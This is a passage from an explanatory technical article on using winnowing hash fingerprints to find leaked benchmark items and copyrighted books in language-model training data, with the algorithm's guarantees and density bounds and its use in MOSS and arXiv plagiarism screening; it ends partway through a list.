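# Winnowing fingerprints for finding test items and copyrighted text in language-model training data

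## What a text match in training data can be evidence of

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The collection used across all stages of training is the model's training corpus. To find out how good the model is, developers run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A test item is one question or task, together with its answer if it has one. Many benchmarks are public, so test items can enter the corpus through web pages that quote them or datasets that include them. Copyrighted books also enter it, often against their authors' wishes. People therefore search training corpora for particular passages, mostly by looking for runs of words that the passage and the corpus share.

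The usual unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of consecutive words, characters or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Its length is k. With k = 5 words, the sentence "The ferry leaves the north pier at six" contains four n-grams:

- the ferry leaves the north
- ferry leaves the north pier
- leaves the north pier at
- the north pier at six

A text of n words has n − k + 1 overlapping k-word sequences (k-grams). If a short text has only four k-grams and all of them contain the word "north", changing that word to "south" changes all four. In a longer passage, the k-grams on either side of the changed word would stay the same.

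Comparing strings of words across billions of documents is slow, so programs use a fixed formula to turn each n-gram into a number called a hash. Identical n-grams always get the same hash, though in rare cases different n-grams can too, which is one reason to read the matched text before accepting a match.

This kind of copy detection developed in plagiarism checking, where teachers and editors look for essays or programs that share passages. Winnowing, which Saul Schleimer, Daniel Wilkerson and Alex Aiken published in 2003, keeps only a small selection of each document's hashes as its fingerprints. People who check language models for leaked test items have mostly used plain n-gram overlap instead.

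### Three claims

Someone who finds a match may go on to assert any of the following:

- (A) This passage occurs in the text that someone searched.
- (B) The model met this test item in a way that makes its score misleading.
- (C) The model memorised this passage, meaning that it can reproduce it verbatim or nearly so.

Only A follows from the match itself. It is a claim about documents, which a person can check by reading the file. The match can't establish B or C because they are claims about a model, and searching a corpus doesn't require running the model.

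A match may not even show that a model trained on the passage, because the text searched may differ from the text used in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, gives the sizes of many datasets as the amounts available for mixing, not the amounts used in training. A match in one of these datasets shows that the passage was available. Showing that a model trained on it also requires a record of the data used in the training run.

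People confuse the presence of test items in training data with an inflated benchmark score partly because "contamination" can mean either. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) departs from the traditional meaning, the inclusion of test items in the training data, and defines contamination as a benchmark score that is artificially high and does not carry over to similar tasks. It argues that today's enormous corpora almost guarantee some inclusion, so inclusion alone is weak evidence about whether to trust a score. That is fair, but the new definition leaves no word for the inclusion itself. It is clearer to keep "contamination" for the presence of test items, or close versions of them, in the training corpus, and to treat the inflated score as a separate finding.

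### From a match to a misleading score

Drawing a conclusion about a model from a text match requires reading the matched text and then measuring the model. The reading is needed because many overlaps have nothing to do with leaked questions. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts overlaps between a range of test sets and the Pile, an open training corpus. Some were leaked questions. Others were a news report about Baltimore's Confederate statues, the alphabet typed out as a list, the name of a camera lens and the full name of a court. Another overlap, the stock opening of a law-school admission question, is not a leaked question itself, but it suggests that questions from that exam are in the corpus.

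A match that covers a whole question with its answer makes it plausible that exposure changed the model's score, but doesn't establish it. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on a corpus in which they had planted benchmark questions. A model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) answered 49% of unseen questions correctly and 65% of those it had met four times. A smaller model met some questions 144 times early in its training, but after a further 12.5 billion tokens of clean text it did no better on them than on unseen ones. Both models' training data contained the questions, so a text match could be found for either, but exposure raised only the first model's score.

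The forgetting can also be temporary. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the advantage of contaminated models also faded as training went on. But after post-training, the later tuning that developers use to improve a model's answers, the gap between contaminated and clean models was above two points in all but one case.

Anyone with item-by-item results can estimate how matched items affect a model's score by scoring the model again without them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic items shared a 13-gram with the training data, and dropping them changed the scores of different training variants by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points. A single change is only suggestive, because the dropped items may have been easier or harder than the rest. Difficulty is a harder explanation to support when dropping the same items changes the variants' scores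 by such different amounts. The result can also depend on k, the length of the match. In *HRM-Text* (2026), one model gained significantly from overlap on a reading benchmark when the matches were 13 tokens long, but not when they were 20.

A more direct test is to remove the matches and retrain the model. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) removed the 0.13% of corpus rows that shared 13 consecutive words with a test item, then retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch. This method would miss paraphrased items, and few could afford to retrain a very large model.

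Outsiders can compare a model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on paraphrases. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested this method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. After correction for the gap a clean model shows, those models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, while models that had seen only the legitimate training questions showed no advantage. The comparison missed models that had trained on the paraphrases. Among 47 public models, the rankings on original and paraphrased items were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.997. A score can overstate a model's ability and still rank it correctly, so anyone who asserts B should say what the score is misleading about.

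*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated the effect of exposure by using multiple-choice programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out from the question. Two adapted versions of the same model each received the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The design shows that exposure caused the gain, but the size of the gain depends on the training set-up, so it can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks.

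### From a match to memorisation

The step from A to C also requires testing the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) studied books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers had used for training. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book, computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, and repeated this along the whole text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, continuations with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 0.38% of *Sandman Slim*. Both books were in the training data, so a search of Books3 would have found both and not revealed this difference.

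A verbatim continuation is weaker evidence than it appears unless the test is also run on text the model cannot have seen, because a model might produce a likely-sounding sentence by chance. Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near their threshold.

A search can count the copies of a passage in the training data, and that count is a better hint of whether a model memorised the passage than a match alone. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted passages between 0 and 256 times in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Memorisation grew with the number of copies and was weaker in the larger corpus. When they planted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. Memorisation therefore depends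 on copy count, corpus size and timing, but a list of matches normally gives only the count.

Memorisation also has more than one definition, and a finding of memorisation is hard to interpret unless the investigator states which one it uses. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists definitions that require exact reproduction, definitions that accept small differences, and a counterfactual definition, which compares a model trained on the passage with one that was not.

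### Why "not found" is weaker than "found"

One genuine match is enough to show that a passage is in the training data. If a search finds no match, the passage could still be in a part of the data that nobody searched, or be there in a form that the search could not recognise.

Coverage is the share of the model's training text that someone searched, and gaps in it are easy to overlook. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the original script checked the other data sources for contamination but skipped the logic data, because the script's builders assumed they were using that data only for evaluation. The 175 contaminated items were found in the logic data.

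*K2-Horizon* is a more careful example. The developers looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, extended each match, scored the overlap, and removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. No match with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scored that high. But the published count leaves out two datasets whose clean-up was unfinished, one of which had the highest contamination rate in all the training data. The developers also acknowledge that their scan cannot find paraphrased or translated items. The result therefore shows only that the scan found no GPQA Diamond items in the counted files at that match length and threshold.

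A model can complete a text word for word even when its training data contains no exact copy of that text. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected sequences that a model could complete verbatim, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and retrained the model. The retrained model still completed about 40% of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had remained in the corpus, and some sequences, such as runs of counting, were predictable. Stricter deletion, which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%.

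### Who is searching

How much of this evidence a person needs, and can get, depends on who they are.

A developer checking its own benchmarks has the best access, and before training it can act on A alone. If a document matches a test item, the developer deletes it (decontamination), and a mistaken deletion removes only one document among billions. *K2-Horizon* reports scanning for 208 benchmarks and removing 88,625 documents because of the 18 whose results it publishes. After training, deletion is too late, and the developer needs evidence for B. Even then, its access is not always complete. Zhang and colleagues point out that models go through several stages of training with different data, and that developers may not keep good track of this internally.

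An outsider with an open corpus can establish A independently and can run the released model to investigate B and C. Such corpora are scarce, though. Of 30 prominent models that Zhang and colleagues examined in 2024, four had openly licensed training data, and the developers of five more had published overlap statistics. Open releases can also be incomplete. The K2-Horizon developers do not redistribute their multilingual data, so an outsider who finds no match for a French test item has not searched the French text the models could have learned from.

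A rightsholder with one book cares about A and C and hardly at all about B. Most rightsholders cannot search the corpus, because commercial developers rarely disclose it. Even with disclosure, the search would not be simple. Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) explain in *FindMyText* that a text may be spread over many websites and mixed with other material, and that developers strip, split and reformat documents before training. A rightsholder also has to tell a copy of the book from a review that quotes it. C matters because, as Cooper and colleagues argue, a model that has memorised most of a work might itself legally count as a copy.

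### Counting the errors

A false positive is a flagged match that is not a case of what one is looking for. A false negative is a real case that the search misses. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 50 are really in the corpus, and a search flags 60:

| | In the corpus | Not in the corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
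| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the search flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%.

These figures are for claim A and would differ for another claim. If only 15 of the 40 correctly flagged items raised the model's score, the same search has a precision of 15 in 60, or 25%, as evidence for claim B. Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because a person can read the 60 flagged items in an afternoon but would need some other way to establish the truth about the other 940.

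Real cases are also far rarer in a corpus than in this table. In most of the *K2-Horizon* datasets with any match, the developers found contamination in 0.01% of documents or fewer. At 0.01%, a million documents contain 100 real cases. Even a search that found all 100 would have a precision of only about 1% if it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean documents, because it would also return about 10,000 false alarms.

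## How winnowing chooses fingerprints and which matches it guarantees

Two documents that share a passage also share the n-grams inside it. A program could find every overlap at least one n-gram long by storing a hash for every n-gram. But a text has almost as many n-grams as characters, and each hash takes at least four bytes, so the index would be much larger than the documents. A copy detector therefore keeps only some of the hashes. The difficulty is choosing them so that the detector, which processes each document separately, keeps the same hashes wherever two documents share text.

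The choice of which hashes to keep has to depend on the text itself, not on its position in the file. If a rule kept every tenth hash, adding one character at the start of a document would shift every n-gram by one place, and the edited copy might share no fingerprints with the original. Winnowing is a "local" rule, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken define in *Winnowing* as one whose choice among any w consecutive hashes depends only on those w hashes.

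### The algorithm

1. Clean the text by removing differences that should not matter, such as spaces, punctuation and capital letters.
2. Form every n-gram of length k.
3. Compute a hash for each n-gram.
4. Slide a window of w consecutive hashes along the document, one hash at a time, and keep the smallest hash in each window. If several are equally small, keep the rightmost. Save each kept hash once, with its position.

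The paper's example is a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Cleaning turns it into the 21 characters "adorunrunrunadorunrun", which contain 17 n-grams of k = 5 characters. Here they are in order, each followed by the made-up hash that the paper gives it:

adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98, nrunr 50, runru 17, unrun 98, nruna 8, runad 88, unado 67, nador 39, adoru 77, dorun 74, orunr 42, runru 17, unrun 98

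With w = 4 there are 14 windows, but neighbouring windows often share their smallest hash, so winnowing keeps only five fingerprints. Position numbers start at 0.

| Windows starting at | Smallest hash | Its position | Its 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 17 | 3 | runru |
| 3 and 4 | 17 | 6 | runru |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | 8 | nruna |
| 9 to 11 | 39 | 11 | nador |
| 12 and 13 | 17 | 15 | runru |

The window starting at 3 contains 17 twice, and the rule for ties selects the one on the right.

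A rolling hash computes each hash from the previous one, which avoids reading all k characters of an n-gram again at every step. It treats the n-gram as a k-digit number. In base 10 with k = 4, the digits 2 7 1 8 2 begin with the n-gram 2718. The next hash is found by subtracting the leading 2000, multiplying by 10 and adding the new digit: (2718 − 2000) × 10 + 2 = 7182. The work per step is the same however large k is. Schleimer and colleagues found that, with n-grams of about 50 characters, computing 64-bit hashes from scratch made fingerprinting more than four times slower.

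In the simple version, the last character affects only the lowest digits of the hash. As long as the numbers do not overflow, the smallest hash then belongs to the n-gram that comes first in alphabetical order, but winnowing works best when the order is effectively random. Genomics researchers use the same method on DNA and call it "minimizers". Zheng, Marçais and Kingsford (2023) warn in *Creating and Using Minimizer Sketches in Computational Genomics* that alphabetical order keeps too many n-grams from stretches of the letter A and more n-grams overall. Schleimer and colleagues describe a small change to the rolling hash that spreads the effect of each character more widely.

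The code printed in *Winnowing* has two bugs, which the paper's web page corrects. One line can compute a negative position in the list of hashes. The program also starts with a window of dummy values instead of the document's first w hashes, so it keeps extra fingerprints at the beginning of the document.

### Why a run of length t always leaves a common fingerprint

Suppose two documents share a run of t = w + k − 1 units. The run contains t − k + 1 = w n-grams, so their hashes fill exactly one window, which is the same in both documents. Winnowing's choice depends only on the hashes in the window, so it keeps the same hash in both. A longer run contains several such windows, and winnowing keeps a shared hash from each.

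The song line shows this within a single text. There t = 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 characters, and the nine-character run "adorunrun" occurs twice, starting at positions 0 and 12. Winnowing keeps the hash 17 from both occurrences, at positions 3 and 15.

Any rule that gives the same guarantee must select at least one fingerprint from every w consecutive hashes. If a rule selected none, someone could copy exactly the t units that produced those hashes, and the original would have no fingerprint there to match.

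The guarantee applies to the cleaned text, and only if both documents are cleaned and hashed the same way, with the same k. The window sizes can differ. The smallest hash in a window of 20 is also the smallest in any window of 6 inside it that contains that hash, so a window of 6 selects every fingerprint that a window of 20 selects. Schleimer and colleagues therefore suggest saving work by indexing a collection with a small window and searching it with a larger one. The guarantee length then depends on the larger window.

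The opposite choice is to keep every hash of the query, equivalent to a query window of 1. Then t depends on the indexed collection's window and does not get shorter, but matching runs shorter than t become easier to find.

Two documents with a common fingerprint share at least one n-gram, unless two different n-grams have the same hash. Barring such collisions, winnowing never finds a shared run shorter than k. It always finds a run of length t or more, and sometimes finds those in between.

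### How many hashes winnowing keeps

The density of a selection rule is the share of hashes it is expected to keep. To find it for winnowing, consider two neighbouring windows, which together cover w + 1 hashes, and ask where the smallest of these is:

- At the left end, it drops out when the window moves, so the new window has to select a different hash.
- At the right end, it has just entered, so the new window selects it.
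- Anywhere else, it is in both windows and both select it, so winnowing saves nothing new.

Two consecutive windows of w hashes together cover w + 1 positions. If the hashes are random, the smallest is equally likely to be in any of these positions. The second window adds a new fingerprint only when the smallest hash is in the first or last position, so the density, the expected fraction of hashes chosen as fingerprints, is 2/(w + 1).

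Because w = t − k + 1, the density can also be written as 2/(t − k + 2), so guaranteeing shorter matches requires keeping more hashes. With k = 7 words, winnowing keeps 2/15 of the hashes (13%) at t = 20 and 2/7 (29%) at t = 12. The formula holds whatever the unit, and Seo and Croft (2008), in *Local Text Reuse Detection*, use it for sequences of words. A document of 1,000 words has 994 seven-word n-grams, of which winnowing with w = 6 would keep about 284.

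Schleimer and colleagues also prove that no local rule can have a density below 1.5/(w + 1). Their proof uses two windows with exactly one hash between them. The windows don't overlap, so the rule selects a separate fingerprint from each, and with random hashes the two selected positions are independent. If the position selected in the right-hand window, counted from the start of that window, is the same as or later than the one in the left-hand window, a whole window fits between the two fingerprints. The rule must select another fingerprint from that window. By symmetry, this happens at least half the time, so each stretch of w + 1 hashes contributes at least 1.5 fingerprints on average.

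### The conjecture that winnowing is optimal

Winnowing's density is a third higher than this lower bound, but Schleimer and colleagues conjectured that no local rule could have a density below 2/(w + 1).

Research on minimizers has shown that this is false when k is larger than 1. Winnowing puts n-grams in a random order, but a rule can instead rank them so that the highest-ranked ones rarely occur close together. Zheng and colleagues describe a ranking with a density of 1.68/(w + 1) when k is larger than w. Golan and Shur (2024), in *Expected Density of Random Minimizers*, prove that even a random order has a density below 2/(w + 1) when w is at most k, except for small w. This tiny difference comes from windows in which an n-gram repeats.

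*A near-tight lower bound on the density of forward sampling schemes* (Kille, Groot Koerkamp and colleagues, 2024) makes it fairly clear how much better a rule could be. It covers "forward" rules, which are local rules, such as winnowing, whose selected position never moves backwards as the window advances. It proves that the density of a forward rule is at least ⌈(w + k)/w⌉/(w + k), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For k = w = 19, the settings of a DNA alignment program, a random order keeps 10.0% of n-grams, the best known rule keeps 7.9%, and the bound is 7.7%. Local rules that are not forward can keep slightly fewer n-grams, but the gain was tiny in the cases the researchers could solve exactly.

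The conjecture holds for k = 1, at least for forward rules. Groot Koerkamp (2026) gives a short argument in *The Anti-Lexicographic SUS-Anchor*. If a random string of w + 1 characters is joined into a circle, each window leaves out exactly one character. A rule that selected only one position would have no selection in the window that leaves out that position, so it must select at least two of the w + 1 positions. The same reasoning covers the model in the 2003 paper, which treats every hash as an independent random symbol and ignores the overlap between neighbouring n-grams. The later improvements came from using that overlap.

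For a corpus search with k = 7 words and w = 6, a better forward rule could shrink the index by at most about a fifth, because the bound of Kille and colleagues is 3/13, or 23%, compared with 29% for winnowing. Switching from a random order to one of the newer rules saved 15% of the space in a DNA index with other settings, according to the thesis chapter *Background on low-density minimizers*.

### Keeping hashes divisible by p

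An older method, known as "0 mod p", keeps every hash that is divisible by a fixed number p. It is simple, and adding text at the start of a document doesn't change which hashes it keeps from the original text, because the choice depends only on the hash itself. But the method sets no limit on the distance between one kept hash and the next.

The two methods can be compared fairly when p = (w + 1)/2, because both then keep the same share of hashes. A run of length t contains w hashes, and the chance that p divides none of them is (1 − 2/(w + 1))^w. This chance is already 13.3% for w = 6, and it approaches e⁻², or about 13.5%, for large w. Divisibility by p would therefore miss roughly one in seven of the runs that winnowing is certain to find.

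Schleimer and colleagues considered repairing the method by keeping every hash in a gap once the gap becomes too long. This restores the guarantee but raises the density to at least (1 + ln w)/w. For w = 100, that minimum is 5.6%, nearly three times winnowing's 2.0%.

### Half a million web pages

The formulas assume random hashes, but real text is full of repetition, so Schleimer and colleagues fingerprinted 500,000 web pages. They used k = 50 characters and w = 100, which gives t = 149 characters. Winnowing kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, a density of 0.019855, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.019802. Keeping hashes divisible by 50 gave a similar density, 0.019974.

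The averages did not show that one stretch of 29,983 characters had no hash divisible by 50, so a copy of the whole stretch would have shared no fingerprint with the original. Such a gap would be extremely unlikely in random text, but it can happen on the web because some pages consist of long, repetitive strings, such as sensor readings that are mostly zeros. A string like that has very few different n-grams, and if p divides none of their hashes, the whole string has no fingerprint.

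On such pages, winnowing instead keeps too many hashes. In a long row of zeros all the hashes are equal, and winnowing breaks the tie by choosing the rightmost hash in each window. That hash is a new one each time the window moves, so winnowing keeps nearly all of them.

The remedy, robust winnowing, changes only the rule for ties. If the hash selected in the previous window is still among the smallest, the algorithm keeps it; otherwise it takes the rightmost of the smallest. On a row of zeros this reduces the density from nearly 1 to 1/w. Two documents that share a run of length t still keep the same hash value, because the smallest value in a shared window is the same in both. They may keep different occurrences of it, up to w − 1 places apart, so a program that lines up the two passages by position has to allow for the difference. On the web pages, the density fell only from 0.019855 to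 0.019829. The change would matter more for a corpus with many tables, logs or generated files.

### Runs shorter than t

A leaked test item may share only a short run of words with a document in the corpus because someone has reworded the rest. With k = 7 words and w = 6, winnowing is guaranteed to detect shared runs of 12 words or more. The odds of detecting shorter runs, given below, are calculated from the same random-hash model rather than measured.

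Take a shared run of exactly seven words, with different text on both sides of it in the two documents. The documents then share a single hash. Let q be the share of all possible hash values that are larger than this one. Winnowing keeps the hash in a document if some window of six contains it and five larger hashes. This can happen in two ways:

- All five hashes to its left are larger, which has probability q⁵.
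- Exactly j hashes to its left are larger before a smaller one appears, where j is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the next 5 − j hashes to its right are larger too. Each of these five cases has probability (1 − q)q⁵.

The total is q⁵ + 5(1 − q)q⁵ = 6q⁵ − 5q⁶. Its average over q from 0 to 1 is 6/6 − 5/7 = 2/7, which again equals the density. If the query keeps every hash, a match requires only that the indexed document kept this hash, so the chance of a match is 2/7, or about 29%.

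If both documents are winnowed, a shared n-gram produces a match only if it is selected in both. Let q be the fraction of hashes larger than the n-gram's hash. The surrounding words differ between the documents, so for a given q the two selections are independent, and the chance of a match is the average of (6q⁵ − 5q⁶)² over q, which is 36/11 − 5 + 25/13 = 28/143, or about 20%. This is well above the 8% (2/7 × 2/7) expected if the selections were fully independent, because the n-gram has the same hash in both documents. A hash at the lowest 5% mark (q = 0.95) is selected in a document 97% of the time, while one in the middle of the range is selected only 11% of the time.

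Longer runs work in a similar way. If the documents share m consecutive hashes, a match depends on whether they keep the smallest of the m. When the query keeps every hash, the chance is m(2w + 1 − m)/(w(w + 1)). The last column of the table gives the odds for a rule like 0 mod p that keeps 2/7 of all hash values. (Here p would be 3.5, which is not a whole number, but keeping all hashes below a fixed value has the same effect.)

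| Shared run | Both sides winnowed | Query keeps every hash | Fixed 2/7 of hash values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 words | 20% | 29% | 29% |
| 8 words | 39% | 52% | 49% |
| 9 words | 59% | 71% | 64% |
| 10 words | 77% | 86% | 74% |
| 11 words | 91% | 95% | 81% |
| 12 words | 100% | 100% | 87% |

When both documents are winnowed, the method does worse than the older rule on runs of seven to nine words. The older rule either keeps an n-gram everywhere it occurs or drops it everywhere, whereas winnowing may keep it in one document and drop it in the other because the neighbouring hashes differ. Keeping every hash from the query removes this disadvantage.

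Keeping every query hash makes the search do about 3.5 times as many look-ups when w = 6. The extra work is usually small for a benchmark, since a 100-word test item has 94 hashes instead of about 27. Keeping every hash also lets the search find very short items. An 11-word question has only five seven-word n-grams, too few to fill a window of six, so a strict implementation of winnowing would give it no fingerprints. If the search looks up all five hashes, it has a 95% chance of finding a verbatim copy inside a longer document.

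These odds are averages over many different passages. Repeating a search with the same hash function always gives the same result. Extra copies of a passage in the corpus also help less than one might expect, because when an n-gram has a very large hash, winnowing is likely to choose neighbours with smaller hashes in every document.

### Edits at regular intervals

A single edit does little to hide a long copied passage, because it can change the chosen fingerprint only in windows that include an n-gram containing the edited word. With k = 7 and w = 6, any 12 unchanged words in a row still produce a match.

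Evenly spaced edits are much more damaging. If someone changes every seventh word of a passage, any seven consecutive words include a changed one, so the copy and the original share no seven-word n-gram at the same place. A smaller window or a query that keeps every hash cannot help, because there is no shared hash to keep. A reader would still recognise the copy immediately, since six out of seven words are the same.

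Changing every eighth word leaves unchanged runs of seven words, so an 80-word passage contains ten of them. Each run has a 20% chance of matching if both sides are winnowed, which gives two matches on average, or about three if the query keeps every hash. Changing only every 13th word leaves runs of 12 words, and the guarantee applies to all of them.

A smaller k would catch copies whose edits are closer together, but it would let in more coincidental matches. Schleimer and colleagues recommend the smallest k that still excludes coincidences. In their experience, each type of document has a fairly sharp threshold, just below which obvious false positives become common. They based this on informal checks of sample results, not formal experiments.

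### What the MOSS record shows

The paper's longest-running example is MOSS, an internet service that one of its authors had run since 1997, mainly to help teachers find copied programming assignments. MOSS uses robust winnowing. According to the paper, nobody had ever reported a false positive.

The paper specifies in brackets that "false positives" here means hash collisions, in which two different n-grams get the same hash. Collisions are a greater concern in a corpus of trillions of words. The record does not establish near-perfect precision, because it excludes matches in which the text is the same but nobody copied it, or in which the copying was innocent. Elsewhere, the paper uses "false positives" to mean coincidental matches, which appear if k is too small.

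Teachers expect students to reuse the code they hand out, so MOSS can also fingerprint that code separately and discard anything that matches it. It then ranks the remaining matches by size and reports the largest. A person must still decide whether a match is plagiarism. Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, the service's web page, explains that MOSS cannot determine why two programs are similar.

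A web corpus contains far more innocent repetition than a set of homework submissions. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that the most common n-grams came from menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive strings, and one n-gram occurred 3,270 times. These would all be correct matches under the definition used for MOSS, but they would not be evidence of a leaked test item.

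The record on missed copies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a teacher can report a miss only after finding the copied work some other way. The authors traced every miss they saw to a programming bug or a user's misunderstanding, which fits the guarantee for verbatim runs. But if a student had changed one word in every few, probably neither the software nor the teacher would have noticed the copying.

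## How arXiv uses winnowing to find copied passages

arXiv is an online repository where researchers post articles, usually before peer review. Anyone can read the full texts, so anyone can also copy from them, and one thesis on the site contained 27 pages of someone else's lecture notes. Two studies adapted winnowing to find such passages. In *Plagiarism Detection in arXiv* (2006), Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues searched 284,834 articles posted between 1991 and early 2005. Citron and Ginsparg (2014), in *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, refined the method and compared about 757,000 articles posted up to mid-2012. Paul Ginsparg, who created arXiv, worked on both studies, and arXiv has used the method to screen new submissions since 2011.

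### From articles to fingerprints

Sorokina and colleagues extracted the text from PDF files, converted it to lower case, and deleted everything except letters and spaces. They also dropped one-letter words. They removed most formulae this way on purpose, because the same equation in two articles is not a sign of copying.

They also cut off the reference lists, because two articles that cite the same work are expected to contain the same line. Their program looked for the last heading that read "References" or "Bibliography" and separated the list in about 75% of articles. In the rest, shared references could still look like shared prose. Citron and Ginsparg also removed references, along with any text in quotation marks that they could identify.

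Both studies used n-grams of k = 7 words and a guarantee length of t = 12 words, so each window held w = 6 hashes. The 2006 version winnowed each sentence separately, so it could measure overlap in sentences. A count of shared fingerprints is harder to interpret, because five fingerprints can come from a single run of 11 words with overlapping n-grams or from five separate runs totaling 35 words.

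Working by sentence also limited the 12-word guarantee to passages within a single sentence, and the program sometimes split sentences in the wrong place. It treated a line break followed by a capital letter as the end of a sentence. If a person's name started a line in one PDF but not in another, the program divided the same sentence differently and could miss the match. The windows that Citron and Ginsparg describe run through the whole document, which avoids this problem.

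The arXiv collection contained about 6 billion words. Winnowing reduced the number of hashes by a factor of 3.6, close to the 3.5 that the density formula predicts for w = 6. A further small cut left about 1.6 billion hashes. The index used 12 GB of memory, and checking a day's 500 to 1,000 new and revised articles against it took less than a minute. At the same memory per word, an index of 6 trillion words would need about 12 terabytes.

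### Choosing the settings by hand

Sorokina and colleagues chose k by trial on 7,200 physics articles. They listed the pairs of articles with at least four matching sentences, then raised k one word at a time. After each increase, they read the five pairs with the largest overlaps among those that had dropped off the list.

| Change in k | False alarms removed | Unclear cases removed | Real copying lost |
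|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 words | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 words | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 7 words | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 to 8 words | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 to 9 words | 0 | 0 | 5 |

They stopped raising k at seven because higher values mostly removed real cases of copying. They then kept k fixed and raised t in the same way. Raising t from 7 to 12 words removed 18 false alarms, one unclear pair and two real cases. Raising it from 12 to 13 removed four real cases, one unclear pair and no false alarms.

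This result agrees with the sharp threshold that Schleimer and colleagues noticed informally. But it rests on 51 pairs of articles from one field, and Sorokina and colleagues say that finding the best values would take a fuller assessment. It also depends on the rule that four sentences must match. Under that rule, seven words may be enough to exclude coincidences, but they may let in many when a single match counts, as it might in a search for one short test item.

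### Phrases that many authors use

A seven-word minimum excludes the six-word phrase "this paper is organized as follows", but longer stock phrases get through. The most common 7-gram in the 2006 collection, "this work was supported in part by", was a fingerprint in 12,966 articles, so each of them matched 12,965 others. Adding up every article's matches gives about 290 million, and this phrase accounts for 168 million of them.

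Sorokina and colleagues therefore ignored any 7-gram that occurred in at least four articles with no authors in common. They chose four after checking which overlaps each threshold would keep. More than a million 7-grams occurred in exactly two such articles, and these were the overlaps they most wanted to examine. They kept 7-grams that occurred in three, because two people may copy from the same source. When they included those that occurred in four, the results began to contain groups of articles that shared only a standard paragraph, such as an institution's copyright notice. The rule excluded 429,258 7-grams.

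Citron and Ginsparg count groups of authors instead. Their program links any two articles that contain a given 7-gram and share an author. If the articles form at least four separate groups, the program treats the 7-gram as common and drops it. For example, if Ada and Ben write one article, Ben and Cleo another, and Cleo and Dev a third, all three count as one group, because the second article connects the other two. People who have copied a paragraph often reuse it in later articles with new co-authors. Without the grouping, this reuse could make the paragraph look like a stock phrase.

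Dropping common 7-grams reduced the index by only about 4%, so its main benefit was fewer false alarms. It can also hide real copying. If three groups independently copy a passage from a fourth, the passage counts as common and is left out of the search. Citron and Ginsparg acknowledge this risk but consider such cases rare, and note that an article containing a popular copied passage has usually copied less popular ones too.

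### Thresholds and results

Citron and Ginsparg sorted overlapping pairs of articles into three types: those that share an author, those that share no author but where one article cites the other, and those with neither. They counted an overlap as significant if a pair with a common author shared at least 100 fingerprints (roughly 35 sentences), or if any other pair shared at least 20 (roughly 7 sentences). The sentence counts are approximate because each shared fingerprint typically represents six or seven copied words, but only 3.6 when one article copies the whole of another.

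About 600,000 pairs of arXiv articles shared at least ten fingerprints, or about two in every million possible pairs. Most of the overlap came from authors reusing their own work. Around 100,000 pairs with a common author shared at least 100 fingerprints, and about 3,000 shared at least 1,000. Authors reused text from other people's articles about a tenth as often when they cited the source, and about a hundredth as often when they didn't. Only about ten pairs with no common author and no citation shared at least 500 fingerprints.

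Much of the self-copying was of a kind that researchers accept, such as students including their published articles in their theses. About 7% of review articles, theses and conference papers shared at least half of their fingerprints with other articles, compared with less than 0.6% of the rest.

The same groups of authors stood out when Citron and Ginsparg varied the thresholds. This is good evidence that the method identifies habitual copiers, who have many chances to exceed any threshold. It is much weaker evidence that a particular pair of papers sharing just over 20 fingerprints is a real case of copying.

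In June 2011 arXiv began adding a public note to new articles whose overlap with earlier ones was well above the usual level for their type. By the time of the 2014 paper, about 250 articles a month, just over 3% of new submissions, received the note.

### Matches with another explanation

Sorokina and colleagues found 17,621 pairs of articles that had at least four matching sentences and no author in common. In about half of them, an author of one article had previously written with an author of the other. They discarded those pairs and applied further rules, such as setting aside pairs in which one article's text named an author of the other. That left 677 pairs, about 4% of the original total, as strong candidates for plagiarism. They put another 7,371 in a second list, which contained mainly false positives but also some real copying.

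Citron and Ginsparg describe several ways in which a pair can look like plagiarism and turn out to be something else:

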